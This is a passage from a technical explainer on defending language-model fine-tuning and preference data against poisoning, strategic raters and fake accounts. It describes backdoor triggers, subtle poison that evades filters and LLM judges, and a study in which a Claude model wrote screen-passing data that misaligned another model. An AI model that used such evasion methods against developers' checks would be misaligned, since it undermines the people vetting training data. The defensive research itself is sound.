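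The payments were tested on versions of Llama-2 with 7 billion weights, in games between two simulated groups. In one game, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. A group that overstated its size or played down the other group's wishes got a model it liked better, but the payments cancelled the gain in every case tested. The developer chose from a limited set of blended models.

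Such payments suit customers who want the finished model, but not anonymous users or hired annotators, who expect to receive money. They may also fail against saboteurs, because the mechanism makes people report their true preferences, and a saboteur truly prefers a bad model. Suppose a competitor joins the two hospitals and values a useless model at 30. He reports this honestly, and the developer trains the useless model. He pays 13, the value of Y to the hospitals, and gains 17 overall. Sun and colleagues put each member's preferences on a common scale, which limits what one person can claim but not what a large group can.

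### Trusting raters who turn out to be right

Hao and Duan use neither payments nor a median. A platform in their model works in rounds, for example one a week. Each rater reports the probability $r$ that one of two answers is correct, and the platform takes a weighted average of the reports. Later it learns the truth $p$, which is 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if not, and lowers each rater's weight by

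$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}}\left(1 - \alpha (r-p)^2\right)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the severity of the penalty. (With several questions in a round, it uses the average squared error.) Everyone's weight falls, but an accurate rater's falls more slowly, so his share of the total grows.

A rater who wants to keep his weight does best to report what he believes. If he thinks the probability is 0.7 and says so, his expected squared error is $0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21$. Exaggerating to 1 raises it to $0.3 \times 1^2 = 0.30$. But this depends on the penalty's exact form. Hedge, a standard method that shrinks weights exponentially with the error, slightly favors raters who overstate strong beliefs.

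Hao and Duan judge the platform by its regret, the difference between its total error over $T$ rounds and that of the most accurate single rater, whom it could have identified only in hindsight. With $N$ raters and a suitable $\alpha$, they prove that regret is at most

$$3\sqrt{\frac{T \ln N}{2}}$$

The upper bound on total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, $T$, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. With 50 raters, the bound is 0.42 per round after 100 rounds and 0.042 after 10,000, on a scale where the largest possible error is 1. At one round a week, 10,000 rounds would take 192 years. The bound describes the worst case, but in a simulation with five raters, the best one held more than 90% of the weight after 500 rounds.

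The median's average error may never approach the best rater's, even if everyone is honest. Suppose one of three raters is always right and the other two always report 0.5. The median is then always 0.5, so its regret, the gap between its total squared error and the best rater's, grows by 0.25 every round.

All this depends on the platform learning the truth afterwards. Hao and Duan's examples are traffic, which road sensors record, and whether a radio channel was in use. Mistakes in these checks do limited harm, since average regret rises by at most 0.1 if 5% of the verified answers are wrong. For a medical model, a later biopsy might show which of two diagnoses was right, but no later event can show which of two explanations was kinder. Without a truth $p$, the platform cannot update the weights.

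They also fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to predict whether a radio channel was busy. Over 20 rounds, their method corrected more of the original model's mistakes than any alternative they tried, and the median came second.

The proof that raters will report honestly covers those who want weight, or pay that depends on it. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that people care about what the final model does. Such a rater could report honestly for years and then lie when the result matters to him. In the simulation with five raters, the recommended $\alpha$ is about 0.05, so a completely false report would reduce the leading rater's weight by about 5%. Because he holds 90% of the total weight, the same report could move the platform's estimate by as much as 0.9.

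### When an honest minority looks like manipulation

A rater who reports an 8 may believe 8 is the right score, or may believe it is 6 and want to pull the average up. These two raters differ in whether they would report the same score if it had no effect on the model. Because their submissions are identical, methods for detecting bad ratings have to treat them alike. A strategyproof method removes the reason to lie, so the developer does not need to tell them apart.

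Many methods for weighting raters treat agreement as a sign of reliability. Expectation-Maximisation (EM), a common choice when the right answers are unknown, estimates those answers from the raters' reports and gives more weight to raters whose reports are close to that estimate. Hao and Duan prove that a rater can gain under EM by copying the majority. An honest rater who disagrees with the majority loses weight, and the consensus then looks stronger than it is.

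Similar doubts apply to cleaning a dataset. Fujisawa et al. (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback Through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, developed a form of DPO that finds wrong ratings without a trusted set, meaning a small collection that the developer has verified. They tested it on Anthropic's HH-RLHF ratings, part of which Fu and colleagues had poisoned for their own tests. They report that the ratings contain a lot of noise and that removing the suspected errors improves training. But the ratings record which answer people found more helpful or harmless, and reasonable people disagree about that, so some of the suspected errors could be minority opinions. A better average result would not reveal that these had been wrongly removed.

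An unusual rating may also come from a contributor who has no opinion. In *Position*, a paper on whether ratings reflect real preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues cite sixty years of research in which people answered questions they had no view on, or made up a view on the spot. They say this is common for the value judgements that matter most in training AI.

Disagreement is especially hard to interpret in a narrow field. Suppose again that only two of a project's fifty contributors know children's heart disease, and that the other 48 prefer a plausible wrong answer to a question about it. Taking the median would ignore the two specialists, and a filter based on majority agreement might delete their ratings as errors. Under a payment scheme like that of Sun and colleagues, the specialists could buy more influence, but only if the right answer were worth enough to them. Hao and Duan's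 method could help if patients' later results showed who was right. But it gives each rater a single weight for all subjects, so if heart questions are rare, the two specialists would count for little more than anyone else. Separate weights for each subject would fix that, but the platform would then have far fewer verified answers to learn each weight from.

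## How well can bad data be found before training?

A filter's value depends on both how reliably it detects bad data and how rare that data is. Suppose a developer has 100,000 examples, 250 of them poisoned, and a filter that catches 95% of poisoned examples and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. It removes about 238 poisoned examples but also 998 clean ones, because clean examples are far more common. Only about one in five of the removed examples is poisoned, and 12 or 13 poisoned examples remain in the dataset.

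More generally, if a share $\pi$ of the data is poisoned, and the filter catches a share $t$ of the poison and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the clean data, then the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{t\pi}{t\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

For half the flags to be right in this example, $f$ would have to fall from 1% to about 0.24%. Specialists could check every flag, but at three minutes each that would take about 62 hours.

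Careless work is often far more common than poison, which makes the same filter's flags much more reliable. If a fifth of the submissions are junk and the filter detects junk as well as it detects poison, 96% of its flags are correct.

The dozen poisoned examples that remain are fewer than the 50 to 90 it took to train GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German in response to a trigger, so this filter would probably stop that attack. But a poisoner who expects the filter can submit 1,000 examples, and about 50 will get through.

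### Filters that read only the text

The filters that need the least computation look for copies. A program converts each text to lowercase, removes punctuation, computes a short fingerprint of the result and compares the fingerprints. To find near-copies, it cuts each text into overlapping runs of about five words and measures how many runs two texts share. This takes minutes on an ordinary computer and catches people who paste the same answer into many tasks. It misses paraphrases, and it can flag honest radiologists, who describe a normal chest scan in much the same words every time.

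Signs of machine writing include stock phrases and text that a language model can predict unusually easily. These signs show at most how someone produced an answer, not whether it is wrong, and a two-line answer has little text in which to look for them. Xu and Malkin got better evidence in their survey by recording what people copied and pasted.

Text that is unusually hard to predict may contain a trigger. A filter called ONION deletes each word in turn and measures how much easier the rest becomes to predict. If "cf" appears in the middle of a question about Peru, deleting it makes the rest much easier to predict, so ONION removes it. This takes one pass through a language model per word. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared ONION with several other defences against backdoors that made Llama-2-7B add a malicious link to its answers. The paper classes ONION as a filter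 for the inputs of a finished model, though a developer can run the same calculation on training data. With nonsense words as triggers, ONION cut the attack success rate from 85% to 6% on one set of questions, but only from 99% to 91% on another. When the trigger was a biblical style of writing, the rate stayed above 92% on all four sets. ONION also lowered the model's accuracy on clean questions by 8 to 25 points, presumably because it deleted words that mattered.

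Counting words across the whole dataset works better against a crude trigger. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) flagged examples containing words that were much more common in the suspect data than in a reference set. On a dataset whose trigger was the made-up word "BadMagick", this method caught every poisoned example and flagged no clean ones. On a clean dataset, it flagged 3.6% of the examples.

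Some poisoned examples contain no odd words to count. In *PoisonForge*, the planted behaviour appears whenever the model performs a certain kind of writing task, so the task itself is the trigger. The researchers consider such examples indistinguishable from clean ones. A developer who thought to count names separately for each kind of task might notice one brand turning up too often.

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested three programs that learn what normal text looks like and flag whatever departs from it. They hid 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 clean mathematics examples. The poison was meant to make the finished model reveal other contributors' questions, and each poisoned example looked like an ordinary exchange on the subject. The best program caught 39% of the poison, and 37% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. Most of the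 other settings caught nothing. A filter that caught 39% of the 250 poisoned examples in the opening calculation would leave about 150, more than enough for the German backdoor.

### A model's judgement of the answer

A developer can also use a language model to score each example, for instance on whether the answer is correct, relevant and safe, and then drop those with low scores. This can catch fluent nonsense that a word count would miss, but it takes much more computation. For 100,000 examples of 500 words each, the model must process 50 million words.

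The judge needs testing before anyone relies on it. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes how the team behind Apertus, a Swiss open model, tested classifiers for its instruction data. Volunteers labelled samples, and the team compared several classifiers on them. It then used the one it chose, based on Qwen3-32B, to label the whole dataset. For a medical model, the volunteers would have to be doctors.

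Judges are good at finding overt poison. Draganov and colleagues used one that looked through 1,000 examples for suspicious themes and then removed every example that matched. It caught all of the "BadMagick" poison but also flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset. At that rate, it would flag about 7,800 clean examples out of 100,000. Even if it also caught all 250 poisoned examples, only about 3% of the examples it flagged would be poisoned.

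Judges can be useless against less obvious poison. Furukawa and Oprea's judge caught about 4% of the poisoned mathematics examples, and fewer than 2% of its flags were right, which is slightly worse than picking examples at random. The judge was looking for unreasonable examples, but each poisoned example was a reasonable question with a reasonable answer. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told a Claude model to write training data that would pass a screen like Anthropic's own and still misalign a small model. With enough attempts, the Claude model succeeded.

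If careless contributors paste their answers from a chatbot, a judge built on a similar model may share the chatbot's mistakes and mark them as correct. Using an unrelated model as the judge should help, unless both models learned the same errors from the same web pages.

### Position inside a model

When a model processes an example, each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as coordinates. Examples that the model processes in similar ways have similar coordinates, so poisoned examples that share a trigger or a planted answer may lie close together even if their topics differ.

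One clustering filter, CUBE, trains a small model on the untrusted data, records the position the model assigns to each example, reduces the positions to a few dimensions and looks for dense groups. Zhao and colleagues tested it on four sets of questions and answers, each 10% poisoned. It caught at least 98% of the poison in all sixteen tests and took four to sixteen minutes on 3,400 to 5,000 examples. But it also removed about a third of the clean examples from a set of trivia questions, and 43% of the examples from an unpoisoned set of conversational questions.

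Spectral signatures, an older method, looks for the direction in which the positions vary most and removes the examples that lie furthest out along it. Suppose clean examples have a variance of 1 in every direction, and a share $\varepsilon$ of the data is poisoned and lies a distance $\delta$ away from the rest in one direction. The variance in that direction is then

$$1 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\delta^2$$

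If clean data has variance 1 in every direction and each poisoned example lies ten standard deviations from the clean average ($\delta = 10$), then 10% poison raises the variance along the direction of the poison to 10, which makes that direction easy to identify. With 250 poisoned examples in 100,000, the variance is only 1.25. Real data varies much more in some directions than in others, so the poison would probably go unnoticed.

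Draganov and colleagues tested spectral signatures and three other filters of this family on data meant to give a model a hidden liking for a person, country or religion. The data consisted of short answers to everyday requests, with every detectable reference to the target removed. After training on data filtered with spectral signatures, GPT-4.1 Mini named Catholicism in 72% of answers to questions about its favourite religion, compared with 66% when the researchers instead deleted a random tenth of the data. The test was harsh because the whole dataset was poisoned, which left the filters no clean examples to compare with the poisoned ones. It therefore provides little evidence of how well they would find a few poisoned examples in a large clean set.

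Zhao and colleagues' own method avoids comparing examples. It computes an example's gradient, the change that training on the example would make to the model's weights, for the layer that chooses the next word. This gradient is a large table of numbers, which the method breaks down into 16 independent directions. If $p_j$ is the share of the total strength that lies in direction $j$, the score is

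$$\frac{-\sum_{j} p_j \ln p_j}{\ln 16}$$

The score is close to 0 if one direction dominates and 1 if all directions are equally strong. Clean examples mostly reinforce what the model already does, so their scores tend to be low. A poisoned example also has to link the trigger to a new output, which spreads the change over more directions.

This method caught every poisoned example in every test and took 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, or about an hour for 100,000. It wrongly removed 0.06% of the examples in two clean datasets and 10.6% in a set of web questions. In the opening calculation, if it still caught all the poison, 81% of the examples it flagged would be poisoned at the lower error rate, but only 2% at the higher one. A developer can't easily tell in advance which kind of dataset they have. The lowest share of poison in the tests was 1%, four times the share in that calculation.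 All the backdoors also added the same sentence and link, which a search for repeated phrases would have found with very little computation.

### Estimated influence on a trusted set

The most direct way to test whether an example harms the model is to train with and without it and compare the two versions on a trusted set. For 100,000 examples, that means 100,000 extra training runs. Influence methods instead estimate each example's effect from gradients.

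In the simplest version, the developer computes the gradient of a trusted example and that of a training example, multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the products. Take a model with only two weights, and suppose the trusted example would change them by 2 and −1. A training example that would change them by 3 and 1 scores $2 \times 3 + (-1) \times 1 = 5$, so training on it also moves the model towards the trusted answer. One that would change them by −2 and 2 scores −6 and moves the model away. Fuller versions also correct for the curvature of the error, which is expensive to compute. The developer removes the examples with the worst scores. (The same scores could serve as a basis for pay.)

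Early results on language models were poor. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, mixed 20 harmful examples with harmless ones and checked whether the example with the highest estimated influence on a harmful answer was one of the 20. For Llama-2-7B, the simplest method was right 95% of the time with 20 harmless examples, 29% with 60, and almost never with 230. Comparing the model's internal representations of the examples was right at least 96% of the time in every mixture, but this method was worse at finding all the harmful examples. With 230 harmless examples, the 20 closest matches included only about half of the harmful ones for Llama and 16% for Mistral-7B.

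Newer methods are much faster and somewhat better. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) compress each gradient and use only the model's last four blocks of layers. They scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning set, in about an hour on eight high-end processors. They then removed the 20% of examples whose gradients best matched those of unsafe answers. Models trained on the rest were up to 22% less vulnerable to an automated method of breaking their safety rules, with little loss of ability. Filtering with a language model as judge was less effective.

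They also tested the method on the insecure code that causes emergent misalignment. They took two models that other researchers had trained on such code, collected each model's harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and compared the gradients of these answers with those of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure programs. When one program of each kind was picked at random, the insecure one scored higher 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model and 60.4% for a Qwen model, where chance is 50%. This shows a connection between bad code and unrelated bad advice. But measuring it required a misaligned model, so a developer could use the method in this form only after a first training run had gone wrong.

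Influence methods also need an example of the harm. *f-INE* (2025) reports a test on instructions slanted against Joe Biden, in which the top 20% of examples by influence contained over 60% of the slanted ones, compared with 44% for an older method, LESS. The researchers measured influence on questions about Biden, so they already knew the target of the slanted data. Li and colleagues also found backdoor examples by starting from an input that contained the trigger. A trusted set of ordinary medical questions contains no trigger, so a poisoned example may have no measurable effect on the model's answers to them.

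Such filters can also find harmless-looking data that unintentionally makes a model less safe. Reddy and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning on 100 such examples, many of them lists and mathematics questions, made a model comply with over 70% of harmful requests, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. *DataShield* (2026) describes a filter that ranks examples by how far they shift the model's internal state towards compliance. Removing the riskiest 20% of 10,000 public examples reduced the damage from fine-tuning, but some models still ended up much less safe than they were before fine-tuning.

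### Judging contributors as well as examples

Suppose the examples in the opening calculation came from 100 contributors, who supplied 1,000 each, and one of them wrote all 250 poisoned ones. The filter flags about 10 examples from each honest contributor and about 245 from the poisoner. The developer can then discard everything the poisoner submitted, including the dozen poisoned examples the filter missed.

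Pooling each contributor's flags also makes a weak filter useful. Suppose a filter catches only 20% of poisoned examples and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones, and each of fifty contributors supplies 100 examples. A saboteur whose examples are all poisoned gets about 20 flags. An honest contributor gets about one, and has roughly one chance in 2,000 of getting six or more. If the developer rejects anyone with six or more flags, this removes all 100 poisoned examples, whereas deleting only the flagged ones would leave about 80.

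*Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (2026) uses the same principle. It combines influence scores across a batch of requests for code to test whether the batch is malicious. In the best case, the method ranked a malicious batch above a harmless one 98% of the time. The study tested requests to a finished model, but the statistics would be the same for a contributor's submissions.

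Finding poisoned examples depends on knowing who submitted what. If a saboteur spreads 250 poisoned examples over 250 accounts that otherwise submit honest work, each account gets only about one more flag than it otherwise would.

### Estimating reliability from disagreement

When several people label the same items, a developer can estimate how reliable each of them is without knowing any of the right answers. Suppose three people classify skin lesions as benign or malignant, half the lesions are of each kind, and their mistakes are independent. Ann and Ben agree on 82% of the lesions, while Cara agrees with each of them on 58%. If $a$ is Ann's accuracy and $b$ is Ben's, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

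$$P(\text{agree}) = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

Writing $\alpha = 2a-1$ and $\beta = 2b-1$ turns this into $2P - 1 = \alpha\beta$. With $\gamma$ for Cara, the three agreement rates give $\alpha\beta = 0.64$ and $\alpha\gamma = \beta\gamma = 0.16$. Multiplying the two products that contain $\alpha$ and dividing by the third gives $\alpha^2 = 0.64 \times 0.16 / 0.16 = 0.64$, so $\alpha$ is 0.8 and Ann is right 90% of the time. Ben's accuracy is also 90%, and Cara's is 60%. (The equations would fit equally well if all three were wrong as often as they now appear to be right, so the method has to assume that people do better than chance.)

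The Dawid–Skene method, published in 1979, extends this idea to any number of people and categories. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) describes it as estimating the true labels and a table of each annotator's errors together. A common way to start is to take the majority vote as the truth. The method then counts, for each person $j$, how often he gives label $l$ to items whose true label seems to be $k$. These shares, $C^{(j)}_{k,l}$, are his error table. It uses the tables to recalculate the probability that item $i$ truly belongs to category $k$:

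$$p_i(k) \propto \pi_k \prod_j C^{(j)}_{k,\,l_{ij}}$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the overall share of category $k$, and $l_{ij}$ is the label that person $j$ gave. The method repeats the two steps until the numbers stop changing. When two labels are equally common, one person who is right 90% of the time outweighs five who are right 60% of the time. The tables also show what kind of mistakes each person makes, so a doctor who calls too many harmless lesions malignant still provides good evidence when he calls one benign.

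Comparing several people's answers to the same item works well against raters who click at random, since they agree with others only by chance. It is less suited to written answers, because two people rarely write the same one. It also requires the developer to pay several people for each item.

### Several accounts, one person

The formula multiplies the contributors' probabilities together, which is correct only if their mistakes are independent. If one person controls several accounts, they aren't.

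Suppose Ann is still right 90% of the time, but Cara, who is right 60% of the time, now controls both of the other accounts and submits the same labels from each. Her accounts always agree with each other, and each agrees with Ann 58% of the time. The calculation now estimates that Cara's accounts are 100% accurate and Ann is 58% accurate, because it treats Cara's labels as the correct ones.

One person can defeat the method without controlling most of the accounts. Suppose nine honest people are each right 90% of the time, and someone else answers at random but identically from five accounts. Either the nine are accurate and the five accounts always agree by coincidence, or the five accounts are right and the nine are guessing. For a typical item, the labels have a probability of about 0.0017 under the first explanation and 0.0020 under the second, and over hundreds of items this small difference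 compounds until the second fits the labels far better. With four accounts, the first fits better. Starting from the majority vote may keep the method near the honest solution even with five, but the data no longer favours it. People who collude, or who all paste from the same chatbot, have the same effect.

Identical answers are also a clue that one person is running several accounts. Two honest people with 90% accuracy agree on 82% of items, and have about one chance in 20,000 of agreeing on fifty in a row. Honest people agree more often on easy items, so the best evidence is a pair of accounts that keep making the same unusual mistakes. A careful cheat can hide this by changing a few answers on each account. Platforms do catch some people. The Kenyan organiser said that Outlier had blocked forty of his accounts, but his case doesn't show how many people platforms miss.

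A developer can also anchor the estimates with items whose answers he knows. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied Dawid–Skene to labels from two language models and set the starting values from 400 items that people had labelled. With such items in the lesion example, Cara's 60% would show up at once on both accounts. Golden questions serve the same purpose during the work. Neither method will expose a saboteur who mislabels only the items about one drug.

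### Correct data that looks wrong

False flags are seldom random. Text filters tend to flag rare words, clustering filters flag small groups, and Dawid–Skene flags people who disagree with the rest. Good work in an unusual speciality can have all of these traits. Suppose a set of 5,000 medical examples includes 200 on children's heart disease, and a filter wrongly flags 1% of the whole set, or 50 examples. If all 50 are about children's heart disease and the developer removes them, the model loses a quarter of its training examples on that subject, even though the filter's overall figures still look excellent.

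Standard Dawid–Skene makes this worse because it assumes that a person is equally reliable on every item of a given category. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) compares it with GLAD, a later method that gives each item a difficulty and each person a single level of ability. Disagreeing with others therefore lowers a person's estimated ability less on a hard item than on an easy one. But GLAD infers difficulty from the labels, so a question on which 48 generalists outvote two heart specialists looks easy. Like Hao and Duan's single weight, GLAD's single level of ability can't reflect expertise in one subject.

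Developers can lose fewer good examples by sending flagged ones to a second specialist instead of deleting them. This costs more, but it fits Epifano's finding that correcting bad medical answers works better than removing them. Developers can also compare examples only with others on the same subject. This stops examples in small specialities from looking unusual, but it leaves fewer to compare, and a filter may not find any pattern in only thirty.

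### The limit of judging each piece alone

Filters that look at one example at a time cannot catch some poisoned data. An answer can usually be worded well in several ways, and a poisoner can choose among them so that the pattern of choices carries information to the model. An honest contributor might have written any one of these answers, so a filter that rejects it would also reject the same answer from an honest contributor. In *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) built attacks of this kind entirely from harmless answers that the model itself had given.

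The limit applies to a filter that hasn't been given a description of the pattern. Draganov and colleagues rebuilt two of these attacks with harmless quiz questions and gave a GPT-5 judge a full description of the code. The judge removed all the coded examples and none of the ordinary ones. But when they gave a judge a full description of their own attack, it caught at most 6% of the poison, hardly more than the share of clean data that such filters flag by mistake. That attack seems to use no code, only a slight tendency spread over thousands of answers. Having another model rewrite every answer didn't reliably remove the tendency either.

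Testing each contributor's whole batch finds patterns that aren't visible in single examples, but Clarke and colleagues showed that a batch that does nothing on its own can create a backdoor once the developer adds clean data. To catch this, a developer with fifty contributors would have to train once on all the data, then fifty more times, leaving out a different batch each time. Even then, the developer would need an input containing the trigger to see any difference.

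### Records of where data came from

Filters check data after it arrives, while provenance records show who supplied each example, through which account, and what has happened to it since. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers commonly rely on crowdsourced and open-source instruction data, which is hard to vet.

The most specific advice comes from *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, published by OWASP, an industry body for software security. It asks developers to track the origins of their data and every change to it, preferably in a machine-readable list of the model's components, and to verify that the data is legitimate at each stage of development. It also asks them to vet data vendors rigorously and to keep earlier versions of each dataset so that they can detect tampering. This advice is voluntary, but the European Union's AI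 Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have data-management practices that cover, among other things, the origin of their training data.

Version records would help in a case like Scale AI's, where outsiders could edit some project documents, because comparing a document with its earlier copy would reveal any change. Records of origin let reviewers combine the flags on each contributor's submissions, and withdraw everything a person submitted if they later turn out to be a saboteur. The reliability of these records depends on identity checks. If a worker in Kenya rents a Canadian's account, the records will attribute the worker's data to the Canadian.

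## What can training and testing do about the bad data that remains?

Bad data that gets past a filter does harm only if it has enough weight in training. A developer can limit that weight by changing how training treats surprising examples, or by training many models on separate parts of the data and combining their outputs by vote. After training, the developer can test the model and try to remove any remaining harm with further training.

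### Training that discounts surprising ratings

Training weights each rating by $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the rater's choice, so wrong ratings are often among those that affect the model most. The simplest remedy is to ignore the ratings that fit worst. In a method from *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024), a developer who expects 5% of the ratings to be wrong fits the scores to the 95% that match them best.

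Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, keep all the ratings but treat wrong ones as rare exceptions. Their method, R3M, gives each rating its own correction $\delta$, which can excuse it from agreeing with the scores. If $g$ is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, training minimises

$$-\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-(g+\delta)}} + \lambda\,|\delta|$$

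The second term makes corrections costly, so most of them stay at zero. The best correction for a given gap is

$$\delta = \max\left(\ln\left(\frac{1}{\lambda}-1\right) - g,\; 0\right)$$

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.2, so that the logarithm is 1.39. A rating that agrees with a two-point lead needs no correction, but one that contradicts it has $g=-2$ and gets a correction of 3.39. This lowers its push from 0.88 to 0.2, since $\lambda$ is the maximum push for any rating.

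Hölder-DPO, the form of DPO that Fujisawa et al. used to find wrong ratings, goes further. In their analysis, a rating's influence is proportional to $p^\gamma(1-p)$, with $\gamma$ usually set to 2, so it almost vanishes when the model assigns the rating a very low probability. The table compares the three rules.

| Probability the model gives to the rater's choice | Ordinary DPO | R3M, $\lambda = 0.2$ | Hölder-DPO, $\gamma = 2$ |
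|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.081 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.125 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.009 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.0001 |

Bukharin and colleagues tested R3M on Llama-2-7B with two public sets of human ratings. They used Claude 3 Sonnet to compare the trained models' answers with those of the model before preference training. On dialogue, R3M's answers won 64.1% of these comparisons and ordinary DPO's won 59.9%. On summaries, the figures were 62.1% and 57.7%. With 800 test prompts per task, differences of this size could be partly chance, though R3M did better on both tasks.

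R3M works less well against carefully chosen false ratings. In simulated robot tasks, the researchers flipped about a quarter of the ratings, picking the pairs where the right choice was clearest. Robots trained the ordinary way achieved 8% to 21% of what they could achieve with the true scores, and R3M raised this only to 16% to 26%.

A proof also shows that R3M recovers the true scores as ratings accumulate, provided the share of wrong ratings keeps shrinking. The number of wrong ratings may grow from 100 in 10,000 to 1,000 in a million, but if 1% are always wrong, the proof doesn't guarantee that the error will disappear. The proof also uses a penalty so strong that every correction is zero ($\lambda = 1$ in the formula for $\delta$). The guarantee therefore applies equally to ordinary training and can't explain why R3M does better.

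Fujisawa et al. tested Hölder-DPO with 40% of the ratings flipped at random. GPT-4 rated the answers of one 8-billion-parameter model above reference answers 63% of the time when the model was trained with Hölder-DPO, compared with 58% when it was trained with ordinary DPO. They assume that a well-trained model would assign very low probability to the wrong ratings. This assumption fits random flips, but not a contributor who strategically exaggerates a reasonable opinion.

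The two methods also gave different estimates of how many of Anthropic's dialogue ratings were wrong. R3M marked 1.2% as exceptions, while Fujisawa et al. estimated that about 25% were errors. Both methods can treat honest disagreement as error. If 90 of 100 honest raters prefer answer A, ordinary training leads the model to give A a probability of 90%. With R3M's cap at 0.2, the pushes from the two groups of raters balance when $90(1-p) = 10 \times 0.2$, which gives about 98%, so the model becomes almost certain of A even though a tenth of the raters disagreed.

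Some training methods use an estimate of the error rate to correct for wrong ratings. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) describes two of them, cDPO and rDPO. With an error rate of 20%, cDPO treats a recorded preference for A as 80% for A and 20% for B. rDPO multiplies the loss for the recorded choice by 1.33 and subtracts a third of the loss for the opposite choice, so that random errors cancel on average. If the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 10%, the rating pushes the model toward that choice with a strength of 0.90 without correction, 0.70 with cDPO and 1.23 with rDPO. rDPO is designed for careless mistakes, so it can increase the influence of deliberately false ratings.

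### Learning which raters to trust

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, combine the model's opinion of a rating with the rater's record. If $\eta$ is the rater's estimated reliability, the probability that his rating is correct is

$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

Suppose the model gives a rater's choice a probability of 10%. If the rater's reliability is 0.9, the probability $w$ that the choice is correct is 0.5, and if it is 0.6, $w$ is 0.14. Training then moves the model's probability towards $w$ instead of towards 1. The rater's reliability is updated to the average $w$ of his ratings, and training and updating alternate. The method resembles Dawid–Skene, but it doesn't need several people to rate the same item, because it compares each rating with the model's prediction.

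Cao and colleagues tried this on ratings from 227 people. They scored the models by how often a judging model picked their answers over reference answers, adjusted for length. The score rose from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama-3-8B and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral-7B. In another experiment, which used a single reliability for the whole dataset, Mistral gained seven points when the reliability started at 0.9, but about two and a half when it started at 0.99 or 0.75.

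On data with no added errors, Hölder-DPO did slightly better than ordinary DPO on Mistral but slightly worse on Llama (39.3% against 40.8%). Discounting surprising ratings can reduce performance when many of them are right.

Cao and colleagues warn that their method could fail if the starting model has badly wrong preferences, because it would then treat the wrong ratings as reliable. A domain model may have this problem on exactly the subjects for which the developer hired specialists. If the pre-trained model reproduces a common misconception about children's heart disease, the two specialists who correct it will look unreliable, and training will give their ratings less weight.

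Other recent work deals with ratings that are uncertain rather than wrong. When two answers are equally good, the rater's choice between them carries no information, and reversing it would not correct anything. *PLC-DPO* (2026) argues that the model should not learn a preference from such pairs. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) penalises the model for being confident when the evidence for a preference is weak. The paper reports that this method needs almost no extra computation and improves resistance to errors on standard tests and a public health task.

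*Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) studies small models trained to pick out names in text, using labels written by language models. Giving less weight to suspect labels during training worked best when the weighting matched the types of mistakes the labelling model usually made. Measuring those mistakes required a small set of clean labels.

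None of these methods is a dependable defence against a backdoor. If a hundred poisoned ratings reward the same trigger, a cap of 0.2 weakens each one, but their effects add up, and no clean rating counteracts them. Hölder-DPO might ignore the poisoned choices if they looked absurd, but a poisoner can avoid that by rewarding good answers that also mention his product.

### Guarantees from a vote

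Suppose a developer divides the data into 50 parts, fine-tunes a separate model on each, and has the models vote on whether a skin lesion is benign. The vote is 35 to 15. Each added example goes into only one part, so at worst it makes one model switch sides, which narrows the 20-vote gap by 2. After nine added examples, the vote is still at least 26 to 24, whatever the examples contain, but ten could produce a tie.

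In general, $k$ changes to the data cannot alter the outcome if the votes for the first and second choices satisfy

$$V_1 - V_2 \ge 2k + 1$$

The rule requires that adding an example doesn't move other examples between parts. A developer can ensure this by assigning each example to a part based only on a hash of its text.

In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) used 500 models to choose which software tool an AI agent should call. They split 50,000 examples into parts of 100 and trained a LoRA add-on for a 1-billion-weight model on each part. Training and setting up all 500 took less than two hours on one graphics processor, but a single answer then took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running the models side by side on enough processors would restore the speed but not reduce the computation.

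For the median request, an attacker would have needed to poison at least 249 examples to change the choice to another tool. That is close to the most a vote among 500 models can guarantee, so the models must have been nearly unanimous on many requests. The vote was right only 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. The guarantee limits only what poison can change, so it applies equally to wrong answers on which the models agree.

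Voting suits classification because the models choose from a fixed list. Fifty models asked to explain a diagnosis will probably write fifty different explanations, each with one vote. They can instead vote on one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, but then every model must wait for the others before continuing. Poisoned data also has to flip only the closest of these votes to change the answer, and one changed token can change everything after it.

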